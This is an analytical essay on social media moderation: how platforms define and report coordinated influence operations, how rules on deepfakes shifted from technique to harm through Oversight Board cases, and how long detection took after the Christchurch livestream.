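| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Accounts work together to mislead, and fake accounts are central | 157 |
| Twitter | Information operations | Twitter can reliably attribute the manipulation to a government or state-linked actor | 38 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | No precise published definition | 65 |
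| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | A loose term that covers spam, "community interference" and similar conduct | 3 |

Facebook reported four times as many campaigns as Twitter, but the two counts are not comparable. Twitter left campaigns out of its archive if it could not connect them to a state, even when it suspended the accounts involved. In 2020, Facebook disclosed a campaign linked to Turning Point USA, a conservative group, in which a marketing firm had hired teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. The campaign also ran on other platforms, but neither Twitter nor Google reported it as an influence operation, in Twitter's case because no state was involved.

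Google and Twitter disclosed Spamouflage, a large operation based in China that used the mass-produced accounts and low-quality posts typical of spam, but it did not appear in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior. Twitter's decision is odd under its own test, since the industry had not agreed that a state was responsible. Twitter also admitted in 2019 that it had attributed 228 accounts to Russia when they more probably belonged to an operation in Venezuela.

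### Does the reporting distort the enforcement?

François and douek argue that these vague boundaries affect what platforms do as well as what they report. When a company classes a network as an influence operation, the public expects a description and often examples or data, whereas accounts classed as spam are only counted in a total. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to call a network spam, while one that wants to look vigilant before an election has a reason to announce as many operations as it can. During the 2020 election, YouTube had no policy against false claims of victory, and it removed some popular videos of fake election results as spam without explaining why.

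Outsiders have their own reasons to exploit the system. The French government sent Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa while people connected with the French military were running a rival campaign there, which Facebook later exposed. Some operators want publicity. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) published a manifesto claiming that it controlled the vote count, apparently to make people fear its power. A platform may help spread that fear when it announces that it has caught such an operation.

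François and douek show convincingly that the incentives exist. They have much less evidence of how often companies have acted on them, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't know how often politically important removals are recorded as spam. The distortion of public understanding is easier to see. Members of Congress praised Facebook, Twitter and Google for fighting "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as if it were a technical category that all three shared.

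They also credit the platforms with publishing more detail about influence operations than about almost any other area of moderation. Facebook let outside researchers examine some networks before it removed them. Twitter published a public archive of posts and accounts, and companies shared leads with one another. In early 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million people who might have engaged with IRA accounts, although the large platforms later stopped sending such notices.

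A Russian operation targeted the 2017 French presidential election with methods like those used in the United States, but the platforms never published detailed information about it. So French researchers still had no public examples of the earlier tactics to work from as the 2022 election approached.

### Reporting up to 2026

Facebook's reports became monthly in March 2020. Meta's list of its disclosures shows that they became quarterly in 2022, and the December 2025 report covered two quarters. The latest, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, covers CIB alongside scams, drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Its CIB chapter covers only networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. Meta says it still aims to report all the CIB networks it disrupts, which it does not attempt for the other harms.

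Meta removed three influence operations in the first quarter of 2025, from Iran, China and Romania. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* states that the company caught them before they could build authentic audiences. The Romanian operation included 658 Facebook accounts and 14 Pages and was also active on TikTok, X and YouTube, according to The Hacker News' *Meta Disrupts Influence Ops* (2025). One of its Pages had about 18,300 followers. Many of them may have been fake, so the count alone doesn't show whether the operation had built an authentic audience.

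Meta has also changed its definition of CIB. An earlier version of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applied the label only to networks that primarily sought "to manipulate public debate". The current version drops that condition. It also replaces the requirement for inauthentic accounts with a requirement that false identities be central to the operation, and operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta removed a separate clause on government interference but kept the one on foreign interference.

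The move from fake accounts to false identities makes sense for operations that hire real people but hide who is employing them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes Russian operators who used freelance social media managers without telling them whom they were working for. Meta does not say in its change log whether such cases prompted the new wording. A count of CIB networks under the new definition would not be comparable with the 157 from 2021.

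Covert influence campaigns have not stopped. In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) covered Russian interference aimed at Spain's elections that month. But popular beliefs about such campaigns are a poor guide to their size. When viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

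### What an AI developer can see

AI developers encounter these campaigns earlier than platforms do. A person who asks a model for ten short comments opposing a tax might be a student, a campaign volunteer or the operator of ten fake accounts. A classifier given only that request can't reliably tell them apart. An investigator who can see the whole account may find that the user also asked for ten invented biographies, translations into four languages and a program to post the comments on a schedule.

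OpenAI and Anthropic now publish threat reports based on investigations of this kind. OpenAI's May 2024 report described five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. One Russian group used them to write short political comments and debug a bot that posted on Telegram. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given any of the five operations a meaningfully larger audience.

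In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial operation that managed more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each persona should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The pattern across the account revealed the operation, though few of those decisions would look harmful one by one. A novelist, for example, could also ask whether a character would like a post about energy policy.

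A developer sees the instructions a campaign gives its model but usually not where the text ends up, while a platform sees the posts but not the instructions. They can combine what they know by sharing leads, as platforms have done since 2017. A developer also can't find a link like the seven-minute administrator unless it keeps records that connect customer accounts.

AI is also making some of the older signals less useful. In 2017, Facebook's systems looked for repeated text, among other patterns, but a model can word the same message differently for every account. The domestic Pakistani network in Meta's 2026 report used AI to produce content in several languages and improve its quality and consistency. Signals that don't depend on wording, such as who administers a Page or who pays for its ads, should stay useful longer.

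### How long the response took

The earliest dated activity in Facebook's disclosures is the first of the ads, from June 2015, but similar campaigns had already taken place in other countries. Facebook first used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) on July 31, 2018, about three years after that ad, although it could remove fake accounts under its authenticity policy throughout that time.

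No one has published a date by which a platform could find these networks reliably, but individual investigations give some idea of how long detection took. Facebook found the Resisters network in mid-July 2018, about 16 months after the network's first Page was created in March 2017. By early 2025, Meta said it was stopping operations before they gained real audiences. That suggests faster detection, but it describes only the networks Meta caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

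François and douek note that no significant foreign campaign disrupted the 2020 US election online, in striking contrast to 2016, but they do not try to establish whether the new policies were the cause. Facebook's estimate that influence operations accounted for less than 0.1% of civic reach is the closest thing to a measure of exposure. Facebook made that estimate before it had the CIB rule and five months before it disclosed the IRA's ads, and the company has not published a comparable figure for any later election.

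## Should a rule on synthetic media turn on how a thing was made or on the harm it does?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is a realistic example that shows a real person. Facebook's rule on influence networks had been based on the conduct behind a post, not on what the post said. For faked video, platforms had to decide whether to ban fakes made with a particular technique or fakes that did a particular kind of harm. The first bans, in 2018, were based on harm. Facebook banned a technique in 2020 and dropped that ban in 2024, when AI fakes were far more common.

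### The first bans were about consent

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user. In December 2017 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found that this user had posted fake porn videos made with machine learning, the first shared publicly. Fans set up the forum r/deepfakes, which had nearly 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on February 7, 2018, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had announced bans in the previous week.

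Twitter's policy on intimate media already covered images "produced or distributed without their consent", so it did not need a new rule. When Vice asked about an account called @mydeepfakes, Twitter suspended it within hours. Reddit split its single rule on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors into two rules, then banned the forums that broke them.

Reddit's ban also covered fakes made without AI. On the same day, Reddit closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, where people had used Photoshop for years to paste famous faces onto porn performers. It left up r/SFWdeepfakes, whose members used the new AI technique but posted no pornography. A ban on AI face-swapping would have closed r/SFWdeepfakes and left the other two up. A rule about consent also needs no new wording to cover later tools, such as the chatbot Grok, which people have used to make sexualised images.

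A reviewer can't tell from a video whether the people in it consented. The first deepfakes were an easy case because they put celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies, so a reviewer could safely assume there was no consent. Reddit acted quickly, about two months after Motherboard discovered the videos, but by then their makers were already moving to Discord channels and their own websites.

### Facebook's test of January 2020

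Political fakes are harder to judge, because people have long mocked politicians by making up things for them to say. In May 2019 a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely on Facebook. Someone had altered it so that she seemed drunk. Facebook left it up, and Fortune (2020) noted that it was not a deepfake, because its maker had not used AI.

Facebook announced a rule on January 6, 2020. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the test. Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these conditions:

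- Someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice and that would probably mislead them into thinking that a person in the video "said words that they did not actually say".
- The maker had used AI or machine learning to combine, swap or overlay content, so that the video looked authentic.

The rule banned AI-made video that showed people saying things they did not say. Facebook exempted parody, satire, and video edited only to omit words or change their order. Its other rules, such as those on nudity, voter suppression and hate speech, still applied to fakes of every kind. If fact-checkers rated a fake as false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and added a warning.

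The Pelosi clip met neither condition, because its maker had used no AI and the words were Pelosi's own. The exemption for cutting words is stranger, because deleting "not" from a politician's sentence can reverse its meaning. Anyone with a basic editing program can do this, and the rule would not have covered the result.

Facebook's deepfake rule covered very little of the misleading video then circulating, and it left alone the best-known misleading clip of the previous year. Owen (2020) pointed out that deepfakes were still very rare outside technology demonstrations and pornography. Owen quoted Claire Wardle of First Draft, who argued that deepfakes were no scarier than "shallowfakes", which people make by slowing down, speeding up or cutting real footage. But the rule was clear, and Facebook had it in place before convincing political deepfakes became common.

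### Twitter's three questions

Twitter announced its own rule in February 2020 and based it mainly on deception and harm. Users could not "deceptively share synthetic or manipulated media that are likely to cause harm". Roth and Achuthan, who then worked on site integrity and products at Twitter, set out three questions for applying the rule.

The first test was whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the item. Editing that changed the sequence, timing or framing of real footage counted, so an item could meet this test without AI. The second was whether the user had shared it deceptively, which Twitter would judge from the text of the tweet, the file's metadata, the user's profile and any linked websites. The third was whether it was likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm, such as mass violence, stalking or voter suppression. Twitter could label an item that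 was altered and deceptive, and could remove it if it was also likely to cause harm.

The slowed Pelosi clip would probably have received a label under this rule if a user had posted it as real, because its timing had been changed in a misleading way. Removal would have been harder to justify, since making a politician look drunk does not obviously threaten anyone's safety.

Twitter's rule covered much more than Facebook's, but it was much harder for reviewers to apply. They had to interpret the post and its context, and then predict the post's effects, which two careful people could easily disagree about. Twitter had consulted the public on a draft and received more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents accepted warning labels on significantly altered content, but only 55% of US respondents accepted removing all of it. More than 90% supported removal when the content was clearly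 intended to cause certain kinds of harm. Some respondents had volunteered their views through a hashtag, so the figures are a poor guide to what users in general thought.

### The altered Biden video

In October 2022 President Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. He put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Somebody later looped the moment his hand touched her, so that he appeared to be groping her. The altered clip went viral in January 2023. In May a Facebook user posted a seven-second version with a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

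That post had fewer than 30 views and no shares, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). Another user reported it as hate speech, and Meta closed the report automatically without review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up, and the user took the case to the Oversight Board.

The Board ruled on February 5, 2024 that Meta had applied its rule correctly. The editor had not used AI, and the clip showed Biden doing something he had not done, while the rule covered only videos that made people appear to say things they had not said. The loop was also so obvious that it was unlikely to fool an average viewer. Meta's other rules did not prohibit the post either. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2023) explains that its hate speech rule bans calling someone a sexual predator only when the attack is based on a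 protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and that its bullying rule allows criminal allegations against adults.

Although Meta won the case, the Oversight Board called the policy "incoherent" and said it focused on how a fake was made when it should have specified the harm to prevent. Most phones can edit video, and the experts the Board consulted broadly agreed that fakes made without AI were common and not necessarily less misleading than those made with it. Meta had also published the rule in two places with different wording.

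According to the Oversight Board's press release, co-chair Michael McConnell was most worried about sound recordings. The previous month, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them there was no need to vote in the state's primary, according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media*. Had someone posted that recording on Facebook, the manipulated-media rule would not have covered it, because it was not a video. Facebook could still have removed it for voter suppression, which supports the Board's argument for basing rules on harm rather than technique.

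The Board recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio and to fakes that invent a person's actions as well as their words, regardless of how the fake was made. It also recommended that Meta state in one place which harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting. Finally, it recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and label every copy instead.

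The last recommendation would remove the policy's main penalty, while the others would widen its scope. The Board reasoned that when the only harm is that viewers mistake a fake for the real thing, a label can usually correct the mistake and restrict free expression less than the penalty would. It also thought labels would be easier to apply at scale than fact-checks, whose coverage varies by language and country.

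### From removal to labels

Meta accepted all three recommendations on April 5, 2024. It planned to start adding "Made with AI" labels in May and to stop removing videos solely under the manipulated-media rule in July. Meta had consulted more than 120 people and organisations in 34 countries, and most agreed that removal should be limited to the highest-risk cases. In a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say. The survey did not test whether labels stop people from being fooled.

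Meta said it would apply the ordinary label when it detected a standard signal that AI had produced an item, or when the person uploading it said so. If an item created a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter, Meta could add a more prominent label.

Meta said it had implemented the first recommendation in full, including covering fakes regardless of technique, but that overstates what it did. The ordinary label still applies only to content made or altered with AI, so the looped Biden clip would not get one. The clip could get only the high-risk label, and Meta might well refuse that because the loop is obvious. Self-disclosure has a more basic weakness, because people who want to deceive others have no reason to admit they used AI.

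Meta also told the Board in a 2025 case that it could not automatically detect AI-manipulated video or audio, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*. A video was therefore labeled only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or if it was referred to Meta's policy staff, and such referrals were rare.

A fake war video showed how little this arrangement could do in a crisis. On June 15, 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted AI-generated footage of wrecked buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. A fact-checker at Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar video from TikTok as false and AI-generated, but Meta did not apply that rating to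 the Facebook post. When the Board took up the case, Meta maintained that the post needed no label.

The Oversight Board disagreed in its March 2026 ruling and said that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board asked Meta for a separate policy on AI-generated content, more frequent labels, better detection tools and the use of Content Credentials, which record in a file where the content came from. The Board was concerned by reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools had proper labels.

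Meta eventually removed the Haifa video under a rule about account conduct, after neither the label nor the misinformation rule had led to its removal. Meta had not looked into the accounts linked to the page until the Board asked about their identity and behaviour. It then disabled three of them for inauthenticity and engagement abuse and removed the page.

The same thing happened with labels in a less prominent case. In November 2025 the Board agreed that Meta could leave up a manipulated protest video, which about 100,000 people had seen, but said it should have had a high-risk label. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that Meta's systems queued the video for fact-checkers, who never reached it because there were so many other posts.

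### The Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video that seemed to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. She never said this. The video looked realistic, but the sound did not quite match her facial movements. The album containing the video also had a photograph of her and other women, with their names, at a protest against the far right. It received more than 5,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

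The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review, and no human looked at it even after both appealed. The other user then took the case to the Board. Meta's specialists examined the video only when the Board raised the case, and they concluded that it broke no rule and needed no AI label.

Meta's ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults but not public figures, according to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). Meta read the statement about rape as a claim about some refugees, which its hateful-conduct policy allowed. It saw no risk of imminent physical harm or election interference. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) reports that Meta also decided against a high-risk label because the video was satire, had received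 little engagement and did not appear during an election or crisis.

The last two of these reasons are weak. A label does the most good before a video has spread, so low engagement is a poor reason to withhold one. People can threaten a local politician over a fake quotation at any time of year, not just near an election. One submission in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* listed the link between labels and election dates as a problem, along with the lack of protection for locally elected officials.

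On September 17, 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. The majority found that it broke the hateful-conduct rule by accusing refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove. The minority was probably right about the intended target. But the fake quotation presupposes that refugees rape women, without limiting the claim to some refugees, so the majority's reading is more natural.

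The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred the milder "AI Info" label, as Meta's ordinary label is now called. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that a minority regarded the video as familiar political satire. Another minority would have removed the video, partly because the harm was grave and partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

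The ground for removal was what the fake councillor said about refugees, not the impersonation. If the fake councillor had instead called for the closure of a local hospital, the hateful-conduct rule would not have applied, the bullying rule would not have protected a public figure, and the majority would have asked for a label at most. So even though the ruling went the real councillor's way, it gave her no protection from having a false opinion attributed to her.

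YouTube introduced a tool for public figures to report deepfakes and extended it to groups including journalists and government officials, according to SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy*. The tool gives the person in the video a way to object, but someone still has to decide whether the objection is justified.

### The Muslim campaigner

On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an altered video of a young Muslim woman. She had given a news interview as a volunteer for a campaign on menstrual health among women and girls from ethnic minorities. Someone used AI to turn the interview into a video in which she announces her appointment to an official health role, demonstrates exercises and eats junk food while giving dietary advice. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that AI-made images and videos mocking her had tens of millions of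 views online.

Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that Meta left the video up because its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover fabricated conduct. The exemption for public figures was not the reason, since the campaigner was not an elected politician. The Oversight Board found that the video broke the bullying and harassment policy and recommended that Meta widen the definition to include deepfakes of private people saying or doing things they never said or did. In June 2026, the Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* had also called for stronger protection for non-public figures.

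This was close to the gap the Board had found in the Biden case, and it shows that a company can correct a definition in one harm category but leave the same mistake in another. In April 2024 Meta agreed that fakes of people doing things they had not done were as important as fakes of their words, and it changed its labelling policy to match. Two years later, its bullying policy still did not protect the campaigner against either kind of fake.

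The Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for dealing with the rise of AI-generated content. It made nine recommendations across the two cases, and Meta had 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The recommendations included showing high-risk content to fewer people and putting a warning screen in front of AI-generated content. The majority in the councillor's case also wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive deepfakes.

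### Is AI a good sign of harm?

Facebook's 2020 test is easy to apply on paper. The table applies it to the fakes described above.

| Fake | AI-made video? | Shows words the person never said? | Covered by the 2020 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi, slowed down | No | No | No |
| Biden, looped | No | No | No |
| Biden's voice in phone calls | No, audio only | Yes | No |
| Damage in Haifa | Yes | No | No |
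| Scottish councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is satire |
| Muslim campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is satire or obviously fake |

The test misses four of the six. It covers the other two, the videos from the 2026 rulings, unless the exemption for satire applies, but Meta had stopped enforcing it by the time people posted them. The Board had recommended that change on the assumption that labels would serve the same purpose as removal, but neither video had a label.

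The use of AI was a better guide to harm when AI video was rare. Suppose in one year people post 1,500 realistic AI videos, of which 600 are harmful deceptions, and another 400 harmful deceptions made with ordinary editing tools. A rule against all AI video would have a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%. Suppose some years later people post 100,000 AI videos, of which 900 are harmful, and 100 harmful ones made by other means. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls below 1%. These numbers are invented, but the direction is right. As more people use AI for harmless purposes, the use of AI becomes a weaker predictor of whether a video will hurt anyone. A label on all 100,000 videos has the same problem, because viewers can't tell from it which 900 are harmful.

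A rule about technique is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer can't always see how someone made a video, and Meta's software could not detect this either. Poor synchronisation revealed that the councillor's video was manipulated, but better tools will remove that fault. Provenance records such as Content Credentials would help, but only for files whose makers use them and leave them intact.

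Rules about harm last longer than rules about how something was made. Twitter's rule on intimate images covered deepfakes without being reworded, and voter suppression is the same offence whether a person or a machine produced the message. But rules about harm are hard to apply consistently. In the councillor's case, Meta and the Board disagreed about whether the video attacked all refugees, and the Board's own members disagreed about the remedy. These specialists had months to think. Reviewers have far less time, so they will disagree too, and a classifier trained on their decisions will learn from inconsistent labels.

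A classifier also lacks the facts that such a rule depends on. It can analyze a face and a voice, but it can't determine from the video whether the councillor said those words or agreed to the use of her likeness. She told Meta that she had done neither when she reported the video, but Meta's systems ranked her report too low for a human to see it. Giving priority to reports from the person depicted would take little work compared with building a reliable deepfake detector. This priority would need some check on identity, since politicians could otherwise use it to suppress real footage that embarrassed them.

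It makes sense to use harm to decide what to remove, and signs of AI to decide what to label or check first. A 2025 Oversight Board case fits this approach. An advertisement used a deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo to promote an online game called Plinko, but its link led to a different game. The Board found that Meta should have added an "AI info" label to the ad and then removed it under rules including the one against misleading links, which did not depend on how the video was made.

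The developer of a video generator has less choice than a platform. Everything its model produces is synthetic, so a ban based on technique would ban the product. It has to base its rule on consent, deception or the person shown. Its advantage over a platform is that it knows where the video came from and can attach a provenance record before anyone else sees it.

### The four dates

Motherboard documented the first deepfakes in December 2017. Platforms had rules against sexual deepfakes by February 2018, and Twitter already had a rule that covered them. Facebook added a rule on fabricated speech almost two years later, in January 2020, and Meta stopped removing videos under it in July 2024, after about four and a half years.

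No date can be given for when detection became reliable. Meta told the Oversight Board in 2025, more than seven years after Motherboard's discovery, that it could not automatically detect AI-manipulated video or audio. The Board was still asking for stronger detection tools in March 2026.

Meta also hasn't shown that people now see fewer deceptive fakes, or that more of the fakes they see have labels. In February 2024 the Board said it would treat its labelling recommendation as implemented only once Meta had published how many labels it applied in the first 90 days. In September 2026 the Board again asked for more data on when Meta applies labels.

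## How long do new harms go undetected, and what sets the delay?

Detection lag is the time it takes before a system reliably finds a new harm. It includes the time for someone to notice the harm, for the company to define it in a rule, and for engineers to build a way to detect it. The livestreamed attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on March 15, 2019, is a good case for separating these delays because Facebook and the police published much of the timing to the minute, and Facebook's rules already covered terrorist violence, so it did not need a new rule.

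### The Christchurch livestream

A white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. The broadcast received fewer than 200 views while it was live. Facebook's deputy general counsel wrote in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) that no user reported the video during that time and that the first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began. Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, disputed this and said he had reported the stream during the attack, according to Business Insider.

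The report that Facebook did record went through slower procedures because the user sent it after the broadcast had ended and chose a reason other than suicide. Facebook sped up its review of all reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it did so only for reports of suicide, according to its head of product management (Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*).

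New Zealand police received their first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., a police spokeswoman told ABC News, as Good Morning America reported. Facebook took the video down within minutes. Since the gunman was already filming when the shooting started, the first user report must have arrived by about 2:10 p.m., at least 19 minutes before the police contacted Facebook. Facebook could have acted sooner without better software by putting reports of violence in the same fast queue as reports of suicide.

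By the time Facebook removed the original video, it had about 4,000 views, and someone on the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed about 300,000 after users had posted them.

### Why the classifier missed the attack

Facebook's classifier for graphic violence gave the Christchurch livestream a relatively low score, according to an internal review dated June 27, 2019. The whistleblower Frances Haugen later disclosed the review, and Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes it. Rosen blamed a shortage of training examples. A classifier needs many thousands, and Facebook had enough for nudity, terrorist propaganda and ordinary graphic violence, but live footage of a mass shooting is rare.

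Lowering the threshold would have caused more false alarms, because footage from shooting games looks similar to footage of a real attack. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were two million and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would get 2,000 false alarms a day, and on most days no real attack. Rosen worried that reviewers would miss the real video among thousands of flagged game videos.

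Facebook's engineers therefore gathered police and body-camera footage, recreational shooting, simulations and military video as substitutes. According to the internal review, Facebook's systems could previously detect violent violations only after five minutes of broadcast. With the new training data and improvements to an existing tool, they could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

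Detection became much faster, but the 12-second figure doesn't measure what share of shootings are detected. A detector could flag half of all shootings within 12 seconds and miss the rest. The old figure of five minutes was itself a best case, since the Christchurch stream ran for 17 minutes without triggering anything.

Later broadcasts suggest that recall was still poor. In 2020, Facebook's systems failed to flag a stream of the shooting of David Dorn, a retired police officer, and a few months later they missed a man's livestream of his girlfriend's shooting. In August 2021, a far-right extremist streamed a bomb threat for hours. The bomb threat is weak evidence against the new detector because engineers had built it to find gunfire. The two shootings are stronger evidence, although a detector trained largely on first-person footage may not recognise a shooting filmed from another angle.

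Some of Facebook's other changes did not depend on recognising anything in a video. Users could now report violence or terrorism in one click. Anyone caught posting terrorist or similarly serious content lost access to Facebook Live for 30 days. Before Christchurch, Facebook could impose that penalty only for an offence committed during a livestream, so even someone it had internally flagged as a possible terrorist could go live. Facebook rejected a broadcast delay like the one television stations use. Rosen argued that there were too many streams for a delay to help and that it would only slow user reports.

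### Why copies are easier to find than new attacks

Facebook found most of the copies by matching hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a video's contents. The software compares the hash of each new upload with those of banned videos. The hashes Facebook used also matched videos that only looked similar to the original. Because this method needs one example rather than thousands of collected and labeled ones, a platform can start blocking copies within minutes of finding the first one.

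Matching fails when a copy has changed too much. People filmed the video off television screens, recorded their computer screens and recut the footage, and some edited it specifically to get past Facebook's software. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It added audio matching to catch copies that looked different but had the same soundtrack. It also shared the versions with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group.

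Of the 1.5 million copies Facebook removed on the first day, it caught about 80% at upload. It caught a smaller share of all copies at upload, because the 1.5 million excludes any that it never found.

Facebook could remove the video automatically partly because it allowed no exceptions, even for news reports or posts meant to condemn the attack. If it had allowed news clips, matching the footage would not have been enough to decide whether a particular post could stay. Instagram had this problem with breast cancer images, because the software could recognise a nipple but not the reason for showing it.

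Matching cannot detect footage of the next attack, because that footage is new. To detect it, a platform needs a classifier that can generalise from old examples, and the rarer the event, the longer those examples take to collect.

### Noticing, defining and detecting

Facebook took less than an hour to notice the harm in the Christchurch case and almost no time to define it, because it only had to designate the shootings a terror attack. Most of the remaining delay was in detection. Facebook could find copies of the video the same day, but a year later it was still failing to detect footage of new shootings.

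Most of the known delay in Facebook's response to Russia's influence campaign was in noticing it. Facebook disclosed the campaign's ads more than two years after the first one ran, and introduced its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour about ten months later. More training data would not have helped much in 2016, because no one was in charge of looking for such networks.

YouTube was slow to define choking videos as a harm, and had no specific rule on them until about a decade after researchers' warnings. Several platforms banned sexual deepfakes within about two months, but detection took longer, and Meta still had no automatic way to detect AI-altered video in 2025.

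These delays call for different remedies. Handling user reports faster helps a company notice a harm sooner, and rules about kinds of risk help it define one sooner, but neither gives engineers the examples they need to train a detector. A company can work on all three delays at once, for example by collecting examples while its lawyers and policy staff are still arguing over the wording of the policy.

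### What a delay costs

Suppose people view a post at a rate that halves every *h* minutes. Removing the post after *d* minutes then prevents 2^(-d/h) of its views. If *h* is 30, removal prevents half of the views after 30 minutes, a quarter after an hour, and one sixteenth after two hours. Half of the views happen in the first half-hour, and only about 6% in the fourth. A platform that takes two hours to remove a post therefore gains little by acting ten minutes sooner, unless it can get much faster still.

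How quickly a platform has to act depends on how long its posts stay active. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of the half-life of posts on six platforms. The table shows the results of applying the formula to these estimates.

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | Prevented by removal after 24 hours |
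|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 18% | Almost nothing |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | Less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 44% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 97% | 50% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | More than 99% | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | More than 99% | 99% |

Removing a tweet after a day would do more good in Schneider and Rizoiu's more realistic model than on these figures, which suggest it would be almost pointless. In their model, interest in a post fades by a power law, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. They studied tweets from the second half of 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam, which people used to dispute climate change, and #americafirst or #americansfirst, which people used in debates on immigration and foreign policy. The median half-life for #climatescam was only 7.5 minutes. If interest halved steadily at that rate, no responses would be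 left after a day, but with the power law about 14% of a post's direct responses still arrive after the first 24 hours.

The model also includes the posts that those responses set off. Each harmful #climatescam post led directly to an average of 0.75 more, so one post produced a chain of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts on average, including itself. Removing every post in the chain 24 hours after it appeared would lower 0.75 to about 0.65 and shorten the chain to about 2.8 posts. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that this would reduce harm by 29%, compared with 13% for #americafirst, where each post led to only 0.44 more. Slow removal therefore reduces harm more when content spreads in long chains, because removing a post also prevents later posts in the chain.

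These results depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, moderators find every harmful post in the chain and remove each one on time, whereas real platforms miss many. The model also treats harmful and harmless posts on a topic as spreading in the same way. It measures harm by counting posts, so a post seen by one person counts as much as one seen by a million.

### Evidence from real posts

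Community notes on X allow a better test because researchers can compare a post's spread before and after a note appears. Users write these corrections, and X displays one under a post once enough other users have rated it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) examined 237,180 fact-checked posts that users had shared more than 431 million times. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by an average of 61.2% compared with similar posts that had no note.

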